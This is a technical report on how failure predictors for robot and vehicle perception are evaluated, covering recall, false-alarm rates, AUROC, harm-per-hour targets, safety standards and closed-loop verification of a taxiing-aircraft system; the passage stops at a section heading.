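# Evaluation metrics for failure prediction and what closed-loop safety requires

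## Failure predictors, alarms and the four possible outcomes

A robot that steers by camera acts on the output of a perception system, usually a neural network that finds pedestrians in an image, measures the distance to a wall or marks a patch of ground as safe to land on. These networks make mistakes, sometimes with high confidence. A failure predictor is a second model that runs beside the perception system and scores each input by how likely the perception output is to be wrong. When the score reaches a threshold, an alarm goes off and the robot switches to a fallback, such as braking, landing or handing control to a person. The predictor and its threshold together form a monitor.

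A perception failure is an output whose error is larger than the controller can tolerate. In studies of image classifiers, every wrong label counts as a failure. Failure prediction has several other names, including introspection, misclassification detection and safety monitoring. Researchers compare predictors using a small set of standard metrics, most of which start from a count of how often alarms and failures coincide.

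### A predictor for an object detector

In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2020), Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub built a failure predictor for Faster R-CNN, a network that draws boxes around cars and people in street images. They measured the detector's accuracy on each frame by mean average precision (mAP), a number between 0 and 1 that falls when the detector misses an object, reports one that isn't there or places a box badly. Computing mAP requires correct boxes drawn by hand, which aren't available to a car on the road, so the predictor has to work without them.

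The predictor takes its input from the detector's last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers from which later layers compute the boxes. For each map, the predictor calculates the mean, maximum and standard deviation over all positions, and it joins the results for all the maps into one vector. A small classifier then turns the vector into the probability that the frame's mAP lies below a critical value λ. To train the classifier, Rahman and colleagues ran the finished detector on images with known correct boxes that it had not seen in training, labelled every frame with an mAP under λ as a failure, and fitted the classifier to those labels.

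They set λ at a percentile of the detector's own frame accuracies, so a failure in this study is one of the frames on which the detector is least accurate. This definition doesn't account for whether the frame endangers anyone. A detector can lose mAP over a parked car far down the street, and it can score well on a frame in which it misses the one pedestrian about to cross.

When the predictor raises an alarm, the system ignores the detections or passes control to something more competent. Rahman and colleagues tested the predictor on KITTI and BDD, two collections of driving images. When the detector's training and test images came from the same collection, the predictor warned on 52% to 66% of the low-accuracy frames, so it missed between a third and a half of them. When the training and test images came from different collections, it warned on 79% to 82% of the low-accuracy frames. The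 paper does not report how often the predictor warned on good frames.

It does score the combined system, giving one point for a correct prediction, minus half a point for an incorrect one and zero for abstaining. The detector earned more points per image with the predictor than without it in every setting. However, a false alarm forfeits a full point while a missed failure loses only half a point, which is an odd weighting for a car, where missed failures are usually more dangerous.

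### From a score to an alarm

The monitor raises an alarm when the predictor's score s is at least the alarm threshold τ. This threshold is different from λ, which determines which perception outputs count as failures and should ideally be based on what the controller can tolerate. An engineer can change τ at any time without retraining anything. Lowering it adds alarms, some on failures and some on sound outputs.

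The value of an alarm depends on the fallback it triggers. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the usual fallback as a switch to a simpler controller that does not rely on the faulty perception component. Such a controller is hard to design for robots that depend on vision, so many systems hand over to a human driver or make an emergency stop instead. A handover can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway.

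### Four outcomes and five rates

Each case the monitor sees ends in one of four ways.

| | Perception failure | No failure |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | caught failure (true positive, TP) | false alarm (false positive, FP) |
| No alarm | missed failure (false negative, FN) | correct silence (true negative, TN) |

Five rates follow from these counts:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of failures that raise an alarm;
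- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share of failures that raise none, or one minus recall;
- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of non-failures that raise an alarm;
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that point to a real failure;
- prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), the share of all cases that are failures.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists power, sensitivity and probability of detection as synonyms for recall. It calls the miss rate the type II error and the false-alarm rate the type I error.

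The denominators matter more than the names. A false-alarm rate of 5% means that 5% of the sound cases trigger an alarm. It does not mean that 5% of the alarms are false; that share is one minus precision, and it can be 90% at the same false-alarm rate. Recall and the false-alarm rate each look at one column of the table, so neither changes when failures become rarer, provided the failures and the sound cases themselves stay alike in kind. Precision mixes the columns. With recall R, false-alarm rate F and prevalence π,

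precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Each threshold τ gives one pair of false-alarm rate F and recall R, called the operating point. Lowering τ moves this point from (0, 0), where nothing raises an alarm, to (1, 1), where everything does. The ROC curve plots R against F across all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under it.

Rahman and colleagues' results omit false alarms, but their recall and AUROC give a lower bound on the false alarm rate F. For a detector trained on BDD and tested on KITTI, with the larger of the two networks they tried, they report a recall of 81.4% and an AUROC of 0.587, where random scores would give 0.5. Lowering τ can't reduce recall, so the ROC curve stays at or above 0.814 to the right of the operating point, and the area under it is at least 0.814 × (1 − F). Since that area is 0.587, the monitor must have warned on at least 28% of the good frames. The true figure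 is probably much higher, because the bound assumes the most favourable shape the curve could have.

### Which class is positive

The definitions above treat a failure as the positive class. Ferreira and colleagues do the same, counting an invalid input that the monitor rejects as a true positive. Many papers on classifiers instead treat a correct prediction as positive. Their true positive rate is then the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts, and their false positive rate is the share of wrong predictions that it accepts, which is the miss rate.

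The difference affects a popular metric called FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. *OpenMix* (2023), a paper on training image classifiers so that their errors are easier to detect, reports an FPR95 of 22.08% for a classifier with 97.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It defines FPR95 as the probability that a misclassified example is accepted as correct, so correct predictions are the positive class. On 10,000 test images, this classifier gets about 284 wrong. At the FPR95 threshold, the monitor rejects 5% of the correct predictions, which is about 486 false alarms, and accepts 22.08% of the errors, which is about 63 missed errors. A reader who assumes that failure is the positive class would expect 14 missed errors and about 2,145 false alarms.

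Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found the same confusion in out-of-distribution detection. In this related task, the monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data, whether or not the prediction on them is wrong. Papers that cite one another compute FPR95 in opposite ways "without explicit clarification", so Becktor and colleagues add a subscript to the metric's name to show which class is positive. Practice still varies. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats familiar inputs as positive, so its false positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted as familiar.

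Swapping the positive and negative classes leaves AUROC unchanged, as long as the direction of the score is reversed too, but it changes the area under the precision-recall curve. If 2% of cases are failures, random scores give an area of about 0.02 when failures are the positive class and about 0.98 when correct predictions are. Some recent papers therefore report both versions, including *STEP* (2026), on language model errors, and *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026), on uncertainty estimation.

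### Per frame, per episode, per hour

A rate also needs a unit, such as a single frame or a window of frames. Rahman and colleagues counted single frames in the study above. For BDD they used only one frame from each video, so their BDD figures don't show how alarms follow one another in time. A second paper, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020), uses windows of ten frames and counts a window as a failure if its mAP is below 0.4. A detector's accuracy can jump between neighbouring frames because of a negligible change of viewpoint, and a monitor that follows every jump raises needless alarms.

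Studies of robot arms often score each whole run, or episode, as one outcome. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It counts a failed run as a true positive if the alarm comes at any moment up to the time limit, and a successful run as correct only if no alarm comes during the run. It also has a separate, stricter count for alarms that come before the failure itself.

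A false-alarm rate that looks low per frame can be high per hour or per episode. Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames a second and the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame. An hour of faultless perception contains 108,000 frames and would produce about 108 false alarms. In a one-minute episode of 1,800 frames, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999^1800, or 83%, if the frames were independent. But one confusing scene tends to set off many alarms in a row, so the actual chance is lower and can't be calculated from the per-frame rate alone.

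Misses have the same problem. A per-frame recall of 60% may mean that the monitor detects every failure, but only in some of its frames, or that it detects six failures in ten from start to finish and misses the other four entirely. The difference matters for a robot that needs one timely alarm per failure. There is also no common unit for comparing monitors. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation of safety in robot manipulation as fragmented, with separate metrics for screening plans, safe completion of whole runs, detection at run time and recovery.

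### Order, threshold and stated probability

Suppose a predictor gives three inputs the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and someone halves every score it produces. The inputs keep their order, so AUROC and other metrics that use only the ranking, such as the areas under risk-coverage curves, do not change. But with τ fixed at 0.5, the monitor goes from raising two alarms to raising none. Recall, miss rate, false-alarm rate and precision are all computed at one threshold, so they change when the alarms do. Halving the scores also affects how well they work as probabilities. If nine in ten inputs scored 0.9 were failures before, nine in ten inputs scored 0.45 are failures now, so the predicted probability is half the actual failure rate. Calibration metrics such as expected calibration error measure this mismatch.

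In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) treats these properties separately in a small study of five scores for one image classifier, and notes that ranking metrics "do not choose a threshold". One of the five scores is the entropy of the classifier's output, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the ten classes. Entropy ranked errors about as well as any score in the study, with an AUROC of 0.923. But it ranges from 0 to about 2.3, so it is not a probability of error, and its calibration cannot be assessed until it is converted into one.

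Even a score between 0 and 1 may not be the true probability of failure. Rahman and colleagues trained their predictor with balanced sampling, which uses equal numbers of failures and successes. An ideally fitted network would then output 0.5 for a frame equally typical of both. If only 2% of frames on the road are failures, the true probability of failure for that frame is 2%, though balanced sampling does not change how the frames are ranked.

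### Two invented predictors

The metrics are easier to compare on a single invented example. A robot completes 10,000 independent test episodes, and a perception failure occurs in 200 of them, a prevalence of 2%. Each episode counts once, according to whether a failure occurred and whether the predictor raised an alarm.

Predictor A has an ROC curve made of two straight lines, from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0.85) and on to (1, 1), with the false-alarm rate given first and recall second. Predictor B's curve runs from (0, 0) to (0.20, 1.00) and then flat to (1, 1). The area under each is 0.90. The corner points are the operating points of interest:

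| At the corner point | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Failures caught | 170 | 200 |
| Failures missed | 30 | 0 |
| False alarms | 490 | 1,960 |
| Correct silences | 9,310 | 7,840 |
| All alarms | 660 | 2,160 |
| Precision | 26% | 9% |

The straight lines mean that each predictor splits the episodes into a suspicious group and an unsuspicious group, and that its scores don't separate failures from other episodes within either group. A's suspicious group has 660 episodes and its unsuspicious group has 9,340. B's groups have 2,160 and 7,840, and all 200 failures are in its suspicious group.

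Both precisions are low because failures are rare, and they would change with the prevalence of failures even if the predictors stayed the same. If 2,000 of the 10,000 episodes contained a failure, A would catch 1,700 and raise 400 false alarms, a precision of 81%. If only 20 did, it would catch 17 and raise 499 false alarms, a precision of about 3%.

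## How many missed failures and false alarms a safe control loop can bear

Predictor A misses 30 of 200 perception failures and raises 490 false alarms in 10,000 episodes. Whether these error rates are acceptable for a robot depends on how often its perception fails and what happens after a miss or an alarm. An engineer can combine these factors into an expected rate of harm and compare it with a target.

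### Harm per hour

Let n be the number of perception failures per hour, m the miss rate and a the number of false alarms per hour. Each failure counts once, however many frames it lasts. Then

harm per hour = n·m·p + n·(1 − m)·q + a·u,

where p is the chance that a missed failure causes harm, q is the chance that a failure causes harm despite the alarm, and u is the chance that an unnecessary fallback causes harm.

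If a robot's perception fails once per 100 hours and one missed failure in ten causes harm, a target of at most 10⁻⁷ harmful events per hour (one in ten million hours) is hard to meet. Even if missed failures may account for all the harm the target allows, the miss rate can be at most 10⁻⁷ / (0.01 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 10,000 failures. A predictor with 95% recall misses one failure in 20, which leads to 5 × 10⁻⁵ harmful events per hour, or one every 20,000 hours. That is 500 times the target. Predictor A, with 85% recall, would exceed it by a factor of 1,500. Predictor B caught all 200 failures in its test, but 200 failures are far too few to prove a miss rate of 10⁻⁴.

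A better predictor is only one way to meet the target. The permitted miss rate rises when perception fails less often, or when the controller can ride out more of the failures:

| Perception failures | Harm after a miss | Permitted miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per hour | 1 in 10 | 0.0001% |
| 1 per 100 hours | 1 in 10 | 0.01% |
| 1 per 100 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 1 in 10 | 1% |
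| 1 per 10,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 100% (no monitor needed) |

The same recall can therefore be ample for one robot and hopeless for another.

The second term of the formula sets a limit that no predictor can improve, because an alarm may come too late or the fallback may not cope with the situation. Even with a perfect predictor, one failure per 100 hours requires q to stay below 10⁻⁵, so the fallback may end in harm at most once in 100,000 uses. Some safety proofs give this remaining risk its own symbol. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) studies a verifier that screens proposed actions and a fallback that takes over, and it assigns a residual risk η to the design-time argument that the combination is safe.

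The first term also averages over different kinds of failure. Harm after one miss in ten could mean that every failure is equally dangerous, or that nine failures in ten are harmless and the tenth always hurts someone if missed. In the second case, a monitor with a recall of 90% might miss only harmless failures or only dangerous ones, so the harm from misses could be anywhere between zero and 10⁻³ per hour, which is 10,000 times the target. To narrow this range, an engineer has to measure recall separately for each kind of failure.

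### Targets in existing standards

The example's figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour is similar in size to the limits in safety standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, a general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For safety functions that run continuously or respond to frequent demands, level 1 permits between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Each higher level lowers the range by a factor of ten, reaching 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at level 4. These figures limit failures of the safety function, not injuries, so they don't translate directly into harm per hour.

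For functions that respond to at most one demand a year, IEC 61508 instead limits the probability of failure on demand, which is closer to the miss rate. Level 1 permits between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and level 4 permits between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. This scale doesn't formally apply to a robot whose perception fails every 100 hours, because such a robot needs its monitor far more than once a year. For comparison, though, a miss rate of 5% would fall in level 1, and the 10⁻⁴ from the worked example would lie on the border between levels 3 and 4.

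In aviation, the permitted probability of a failure depends on the severity of the outcome. In AMC 25.1309, its guidance for large aeroplanes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency limits the average probability per flight hour to about 10⁻⁵ for major failure conditions, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. If the harm in the worked example were catastrophic, the permitted miss rate would drop from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶.

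In satellite navigation, an integrity monitor must warn the crew in time when the position error is larger than the aircraft can tolerate. The International Civil Aviation Organization, in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention, limits the probability of a miss, which is a dangerous error without a timely warning (integrity risk), and of an unexpected loss of service (continuity risk). For a Category I precision approach, in which instruments guide the aircraft down to about 60 metres above the runway, the integrity risk limit is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, and the warning must come within six seconds. The continuity risk limit is 8 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds, or about 0.002 per hour, which is one interruption in roughly 520 hours. That allowance covers equipment faults and correct alarms as well as false alarms.

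Integrity and continuity requirements also apply to a camera. Integrity corresponds to the miss rate together with a deadline for the alarm, and continuity limits how often the monitor may take the perception system out of service.

### False alarms per frame and per hour

A monitor that checks ten frames a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If its false-alarm rate is 1% per decision, it raises false alarms on 360 frames in an hour of correct perception. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli simulated a car at ten frames a second, with a monitor that commands emergency braking. They measured false-alarm rates between 0.4% and 1% per frame, or 144 to 360 frames an hour.

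The acceptable number of false alarms depends on u, the probability that an unnecessary emergency stop causes harm. If u is 1 in 100,000, one false alarm per 100 hours uses up the whole target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. With 36,000 independent frames per hour, meeting that limit requires a false-alarm rate of 0.01 / 36,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per decision, which is some 36,000 times lower than 1%.

But neighbouring frames are correlated, so false alarms tend to come in runs. If each run lasts three seconds, the 360 alarmed frames form 12 separate alarms, and the robot stops 12 times an hour. The permitted rate per frame rises by the same factor of 30, to about 8 × 10⁻⁶. An engineer has to measure how long false alarms last to make this correction. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), which covers monitors that check a mathematical proof of safety while the system runs, avoids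 the conversion by bounding the chance of any false alarm across all sampling times.

Correlation has the opposite effect on missed failures. A vehicle can often survive a short lapse. *Technical-Report: Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) classifies a vehicle's situation by how many consecutive wrong risk assessments it can tolerate before it breaks a formal safe-distance rule: two in the safest class, one in the middle class, and none in the most dangerous class. If per-frame recall is 95% and misses are independent, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000, which is close to the 10⁻⁴ in the worked example. But if whatever hides the failure in the first frame also hides it in the next two, the probability stays near 1 in 20.

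Assuming that frames are independent therefore makes the per-frame false-alarm requirement look stricter than it is and the recall requirement look easier. The same assumption can also mislead an engineer who filters alarms over time. Suppose the monitor acts only after three alarmed frames in a row. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, if frames are independent, the chance that three given consecutive frames are all false alarms is one in a million, so the robot would stop unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. If each false alarm instead lasts three seconds, the filter would remove almost none of them and would still delay every correct alarm by two frames.

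### Rare failures and the cost of the fallback

Precision keeps falling as perception improves. With one failing episode in 10,000, predictor A's recall of 85% and false-alarm rate of 5% give a precision of

0.0001 × 0.85 / (0.0001 × 0.85 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17%.

Only about one alarm in 590 comes from an episode with a perception failure, down from one in four at a prevalence of 2%. For Predictor B, which catches every failure but has a false-alarm rate of 20%, the share falls to about one in 2,000.

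A low precision is not by itself a reason to remove the monitor, since a missed failure may be far worse than an unnecessary stop. If a caught failure never causes harm, the monitor lowers the total harm as long as

π·R·p > (1 − π)·F·u,

with prevalence π, recall R and false-alarm rate F as before. For predictor A, with harm after one miss in ten, the two sides are equal when u is about 1 in 5,900. If unnecessary stops cause harm more often than that, the robot is safer without the monitor. At a prevalence of 2%, the break-even point was about 1 in 29. An improvement in perception can thus turn a useful monitor into a harmful one, even though the monitor's ROC curve hasn't moved.

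An unnecessary stop might be nearly harmless on a warehouse floor, but hard braking on the road can get a car hit from behind, which Terrosi and colleagues call a frequent event in tests of some autonomous vehicles. In *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates monitors for robots that follow written instructions, one monitor had a positive estimated intervention cost even though its false-alarm rate was only 2.3%.

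### From error rates to the chance of leaving a taxiway

The harm-per-hour formula requires p, the chance that a miss causes harm, and a guess of one in ten is hard to defend. An alternative is to model what the robot does after each perception error. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and the controller then steers left, right or straight ahead.

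Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distance into five positions, from far left to far right, and the heading into left, straight and right. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and headings and recorded in a confusion matrix how often it gave each estimate for each true value. Of 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead, TaxiNet read 4,748 correctly, 2,139 as pointing left and 148 as pointing right. Dividing these counts by 7,035 gives probabilities of 67.5%, 30.4% and 2.1%.

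These probabilities replace the camera and the network in the model. At each step, the model uses them to sample an estimated position and heading, given the true ones. The controller picks a steering action for the estimate, and simple equations of motion give the next true state. The model is a Markov chain because the next state depends only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes, exactly rather than by simulation, the probability that the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees.

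Perception errors that count equally toward accuracy have different consequences for the aircraft. When an aircraft on the centre line points right and TaxiNet classifies its heading as straight, the controller steers straight and the aircraft drifts one position to the right. If TaxiNet instead classifies the heading as left, the controller steers further right and the aircraft immediately exceeds the 35-degree limit.

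Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a runtime guard, which this report calls a monitor. It compares the activity of neurons inside TaxiNet with patterns that accompanied large errors on a separate set of images. If an image matches a pattern, the system discards it and takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%. I calculated the last two rows of the table by hand from the published probabilities, following the model through its first few steps from a start on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The other rows come from the confusion matrices.

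| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Position read correctly | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading read correctly | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Right heading read as left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Off the taxiway within three decisions | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turned too far within three decisions | 1.7% | 0.76% |

The guard raises accuracy by a few percentage points but more than halves both risks. Nearly all of the risk of leaving the taxiway comes from one sequence. The aircraft steers right for no reason (with a probability of 26.6%), fails to correct its heading and drifts to the far right (19.9%), and then fails to correct it again (17.2%). With the guard, these probabilities fall to 23.7%, 14.9% and 11.1%. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the three, so these modest reductions together cut it by more than half.

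In the model, the guard also almost never aborts. If each image has a 17.9% chance of rejection, the chance of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But this calculation treats the images as independent. Ten images taken in quick succession show nearly the same scene, and if poor light caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that the model assumes the test images are independent samples from operating conditions that do not change.

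Later work on TaxiNet shows how much this assumption matters. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet read the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. Watson and colleagues built a confusion matrix for each condition and computed the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centre line during two periods of 20 steps, given at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight:

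| First period | Second period | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled model samples the lighting anew at every step, several times a second, although daylight does not change that quickly. Its figure of 0.307 is ten times the true value for a bright day and just over half the true value for a dark one. An error rate averaged over both conditions would be misleading in the same way. The error probability varies by a similar amount for a model race car that locates itself by laser scanner, even though the lighting does not change. In the worst case it was 0.069 on a course of four right turns and 0.338 on a course of four left turns.

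Even with the right conditions, a confusion matrix is estimated from a finite number of images. If the true error probabilities are higher than estimated, the model checker may pass an unsafe system. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) raises this objection against an earlier model whose confusion matrix varied with distance. Păsăreanu and colleagues had already computed confidence intervals for their results, but the calculation was too slow to go beyond three decisions within two hours.

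*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) builds the uncertainty into the model by replacing each probability with a confidence interval. For example, TaxiNet classified 211 of 1,972 right headings as left, so 10.7% would become a range of roughly 9% to 12% at 95% confidence. The model checker then assumes the least favourable probabilities within all the intervals. This gives a lower bound on the probability of a safe run, which holds with a chosen level of confidence in the data.

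Peper and colleagues also test whether the intervals still hold in a new environment. They collect new runs there and compute, for each state of the system, the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. Their theorem supports a cautious version of the test that uses the lowest probability over all states. They recommend the median instead, because a state with few new observations can lower this value sharply. The median is more stable, but up to half of the states may have lower probabilities than the median, possibly including the dangerous ones.

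### Retraining can change the miss rate

Both the formula and the taxiway model assume that an engineer can measure a monitor's miss rate once and reuse it. Terrosi and colleagues call this solution "illusory", because the share of hazards a monitor can handle depends on which hazards the monitored system creates. Reuse would help with systems that change often, since the manufacturer could test the monitor thoroughly once, then multiply its miss rate by the failure rate of each new version.

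Terrosi and colleagues simulated a car driven by a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering and braking. A separate monitor detected obstacles with a laser scanner and could brake the car. They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed each run and let the monitor, which was the same for all five versions, brake during the last two seconds before a crash. They call the share of crashes it prevented its coverage, a term that has a different meaning in risk-coverage curves.

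In traffic with twice the default number of vehicles, the second version of the network crashed 0.69 times per kilometre without the monitor, and the fifth crashed 0.51 times, a drop of 26%. But the monitor prevented 75% of the second version's crashes and only 60% of the fifth's, so with the monitor on, the fifth version crashed more often than the second, at 0.204 crashes per kilometre compared with 0.173. Averaged over four levels of traffic, the fifth version with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. Estimating that rate by multiplying the fifth version's crash rate without the monitor by the share of the second version's crashes that the monitor failed to prevent gives 0.107, which is 39% too low.

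Retraining a perception system can reduce its failures but increase the number its monitor misses. Suppose the system fails 100 times in some period. Ninety of these failures are easy to detect, and the monitor misses 1% of them. The other ten are hard, and it misses 50% of those, so it misses 5.9 failures on average. After retraining, there are only five easy failures but fifteen hard ones. Total failures have fallen by 80%, yet the monitor now misses about 7.6 on average. Applying the old overall miss rate of 5.9% to the 20 failures would have predicted 1.2.

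The car in the study drove poorly throughout, and Terrosi and colleagues present their numbers as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their monitor also checked the car's actions rather than predicting perception failures, but the mechanism would still apply to a failure predictor. Predictors that read the perception network's internal features, like the one Rahman and colleagues built, may have a further problem, because retraining the network changes those features and therefore the predictor's input.

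Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must reassess the whole system after every change to the learned component, which costs much more than testing the parts separately. A cheaper alternative would be to keep a separate miss rate for each kind of failure and update only how often each kind occurs. This gives the correct answer in the invented case, but it works only if the miss rate within each kind stays the same and retraining introduces no new kinds. Developers would need new evidence for both conditions.

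Another reply is to account for the change in the guarantee. The bound on missed failures in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes a term for how far conditions at the time of a fault differ from those in the calibration data. To use the bound after retraining, a developer would have to know how large that difference has become. The residual risk η in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* avoids this step because it has to hold for every action-proposing component in a specified class, so it would stay the same if a retrained component remained in that class. The designer must then justify a value of η that covers the worst component in the class, even if nobody has trained it yet.

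## What AUROC measures and what it leaves open

Papers on failure prediction often rank methods by AUROC, which measures how well a predictor orders cases. AUROC only loosely limits the number of missed failures and false alarms at any one threshold. Predictors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.90, but they trade missed failures against false alarms in opposite ways.

### Building the curve from ranked scores

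Suppose a test contains three failures and five sound cases. Sorted from the highest score to the lowest, they come in this order:

failure, sound, failure, sound, sound, failure, sound, sound.

The ROC curve starts at (0, 0), with the threshold above every score. As the threshold drops, the cases trigger alarms one at a time. Each of the three failures raises recall by 1/3, which moves the curve up by that amount, and each of the five sound cases moves it right by 1/5. After eight steps the curve reaches (1, 1).

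Each sound case adds a column to the area under the curve. The column is 1/5 wide, and its height is the share of failures that score above that sound case. The five heights are 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, so the area is 11/15, or about 0.73.

Counting pairs gives the same result. There are 3 × 5 = 15 ways to pair a failure with a sound case, and the failure scores higher in 11 of them. AUROC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores above a randomly chosen sound case. A tie counts as half a correct pair and appears in the curve as a diagonal step.

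*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a third version that is closer to how a monitor works. Each failure has a false-alarm rate, measured by lowering the threshold until the monitor just catches that failure. The average of these rates over all failures is 1 − AUROC. With an AUROC of 0.90, the false-alarm rate needed to catch a failure averages 10%, though it may be far higher for the hardest failures.

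### What AUROC ignores

AUROC compares failures with sound cases one pair at a time, so the number of each doesn't affect it. Predictor A keeps its AUROC of 0.90 when failures become rarer, even though its precision falls. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, gives a similar example of a tool with an AUROC of about 0.70. Roughly 70% of its high-risk flags are correct when the outcome occurs in half of cases, but only roughly 10% are correct when it occurs in three in a hundred.

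This can be an advantage in research, because the share of failures varies widely between test sets. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, recommends AUROC as its main threshold-free metric partly for this reason. But AUROC still depends on which sound cases a test includes. Suppose someone adds 88,200 easy episodes, such as runs down an empty corridor, to the 9,800 sound ones, and all the added episodes score below every failure. The share of wrongly ordered pairs falls from 10% to 1%, so AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.99, even though the predictor still scores the same sound episodes above failures.

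Any change that keeps the order of the scores, like the halving earlier, leaves AUROC the same. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes this property for medical tests. Even a predictor with a perfect AUROC of 1 may therefore never raise an alarm at a given threshold.

### Equal areas, different alarms

Predictor A puts 85% of failures and 5% of sound episodes in its suspicious group. It ranks a random failure above a random sound episode with probability 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8075, and the two tie with probability 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.185. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.90. Predictor B puts every failure and 20% of sound episodes in its suspicious group, so its AUROC is also 0.80 + 0.20 / 2 = 0.90.

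The false-alarm rates needed for a given recall are very different:

| Required recall | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 10% |
| 85% | 5% | 17% |
| 95% | 68% | 19% |
| 99% | 94% | 20% |

At 99% recall, monitor A raises about 9,180 false alarms in the 9,800 sound episodes, and monitor B raises about 1,940. A raises so many because its unsuspicious group contains 30 failures mixed in with 9,310 sound episodes. To catch 28 of those failures, A has to raise an alarm on 28 out of every 30 episodes in the group.

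The areas are nevertheless equal, as McDermott and colleagues' version of AUROC shows. For B, catching any failure requires a false-alarm rate of 10% on average. For A, 85% of the failures require a rate of 2.5% and the remaining 15% require 52.5%, which also averages 10%. In AUROC, failures that can be caught with few false alarms offset those that require many, but a monitor that must catch nearly all failures has to accept the higher false-alarm rate.

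The two ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 17% and a recall of about 87%. A is better at lower false-alarm rates and B at higher ones. When one curve lies on or above the other everywhere, the larger area identifies the better predictor at every threshold. *The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020) states this condition for comparing predictors by area and warns that the comparison can mislead when the curves cross.

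A similar reversal occurs in breast cancer screening. *TRUST* (2026) compares five versions of a model that dismisses cases unlikely to be cancer while keeping recall high. On one dataset, the version with the lowest AUROC dismissed the largest share of cases at both recall targets, most likely because its ROC curve crosses the others.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents a failure predictor for a detector that finds road users in laser scans. A frame counts as a failure if the detector misses at least one road user in the corridor ahead of the car. When the predictor used features from all three layers tested, increasing its input from one frame to four consecutive frames raised AUROC from 0.679 to 0.692 but left the false-alarm rate at 95% recall at about 83%. Increasing the input to eight frames raised AUROC by only another 0.005 but lowered the false-alarm rate to 77%.

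### How much a high AUROC guarantees

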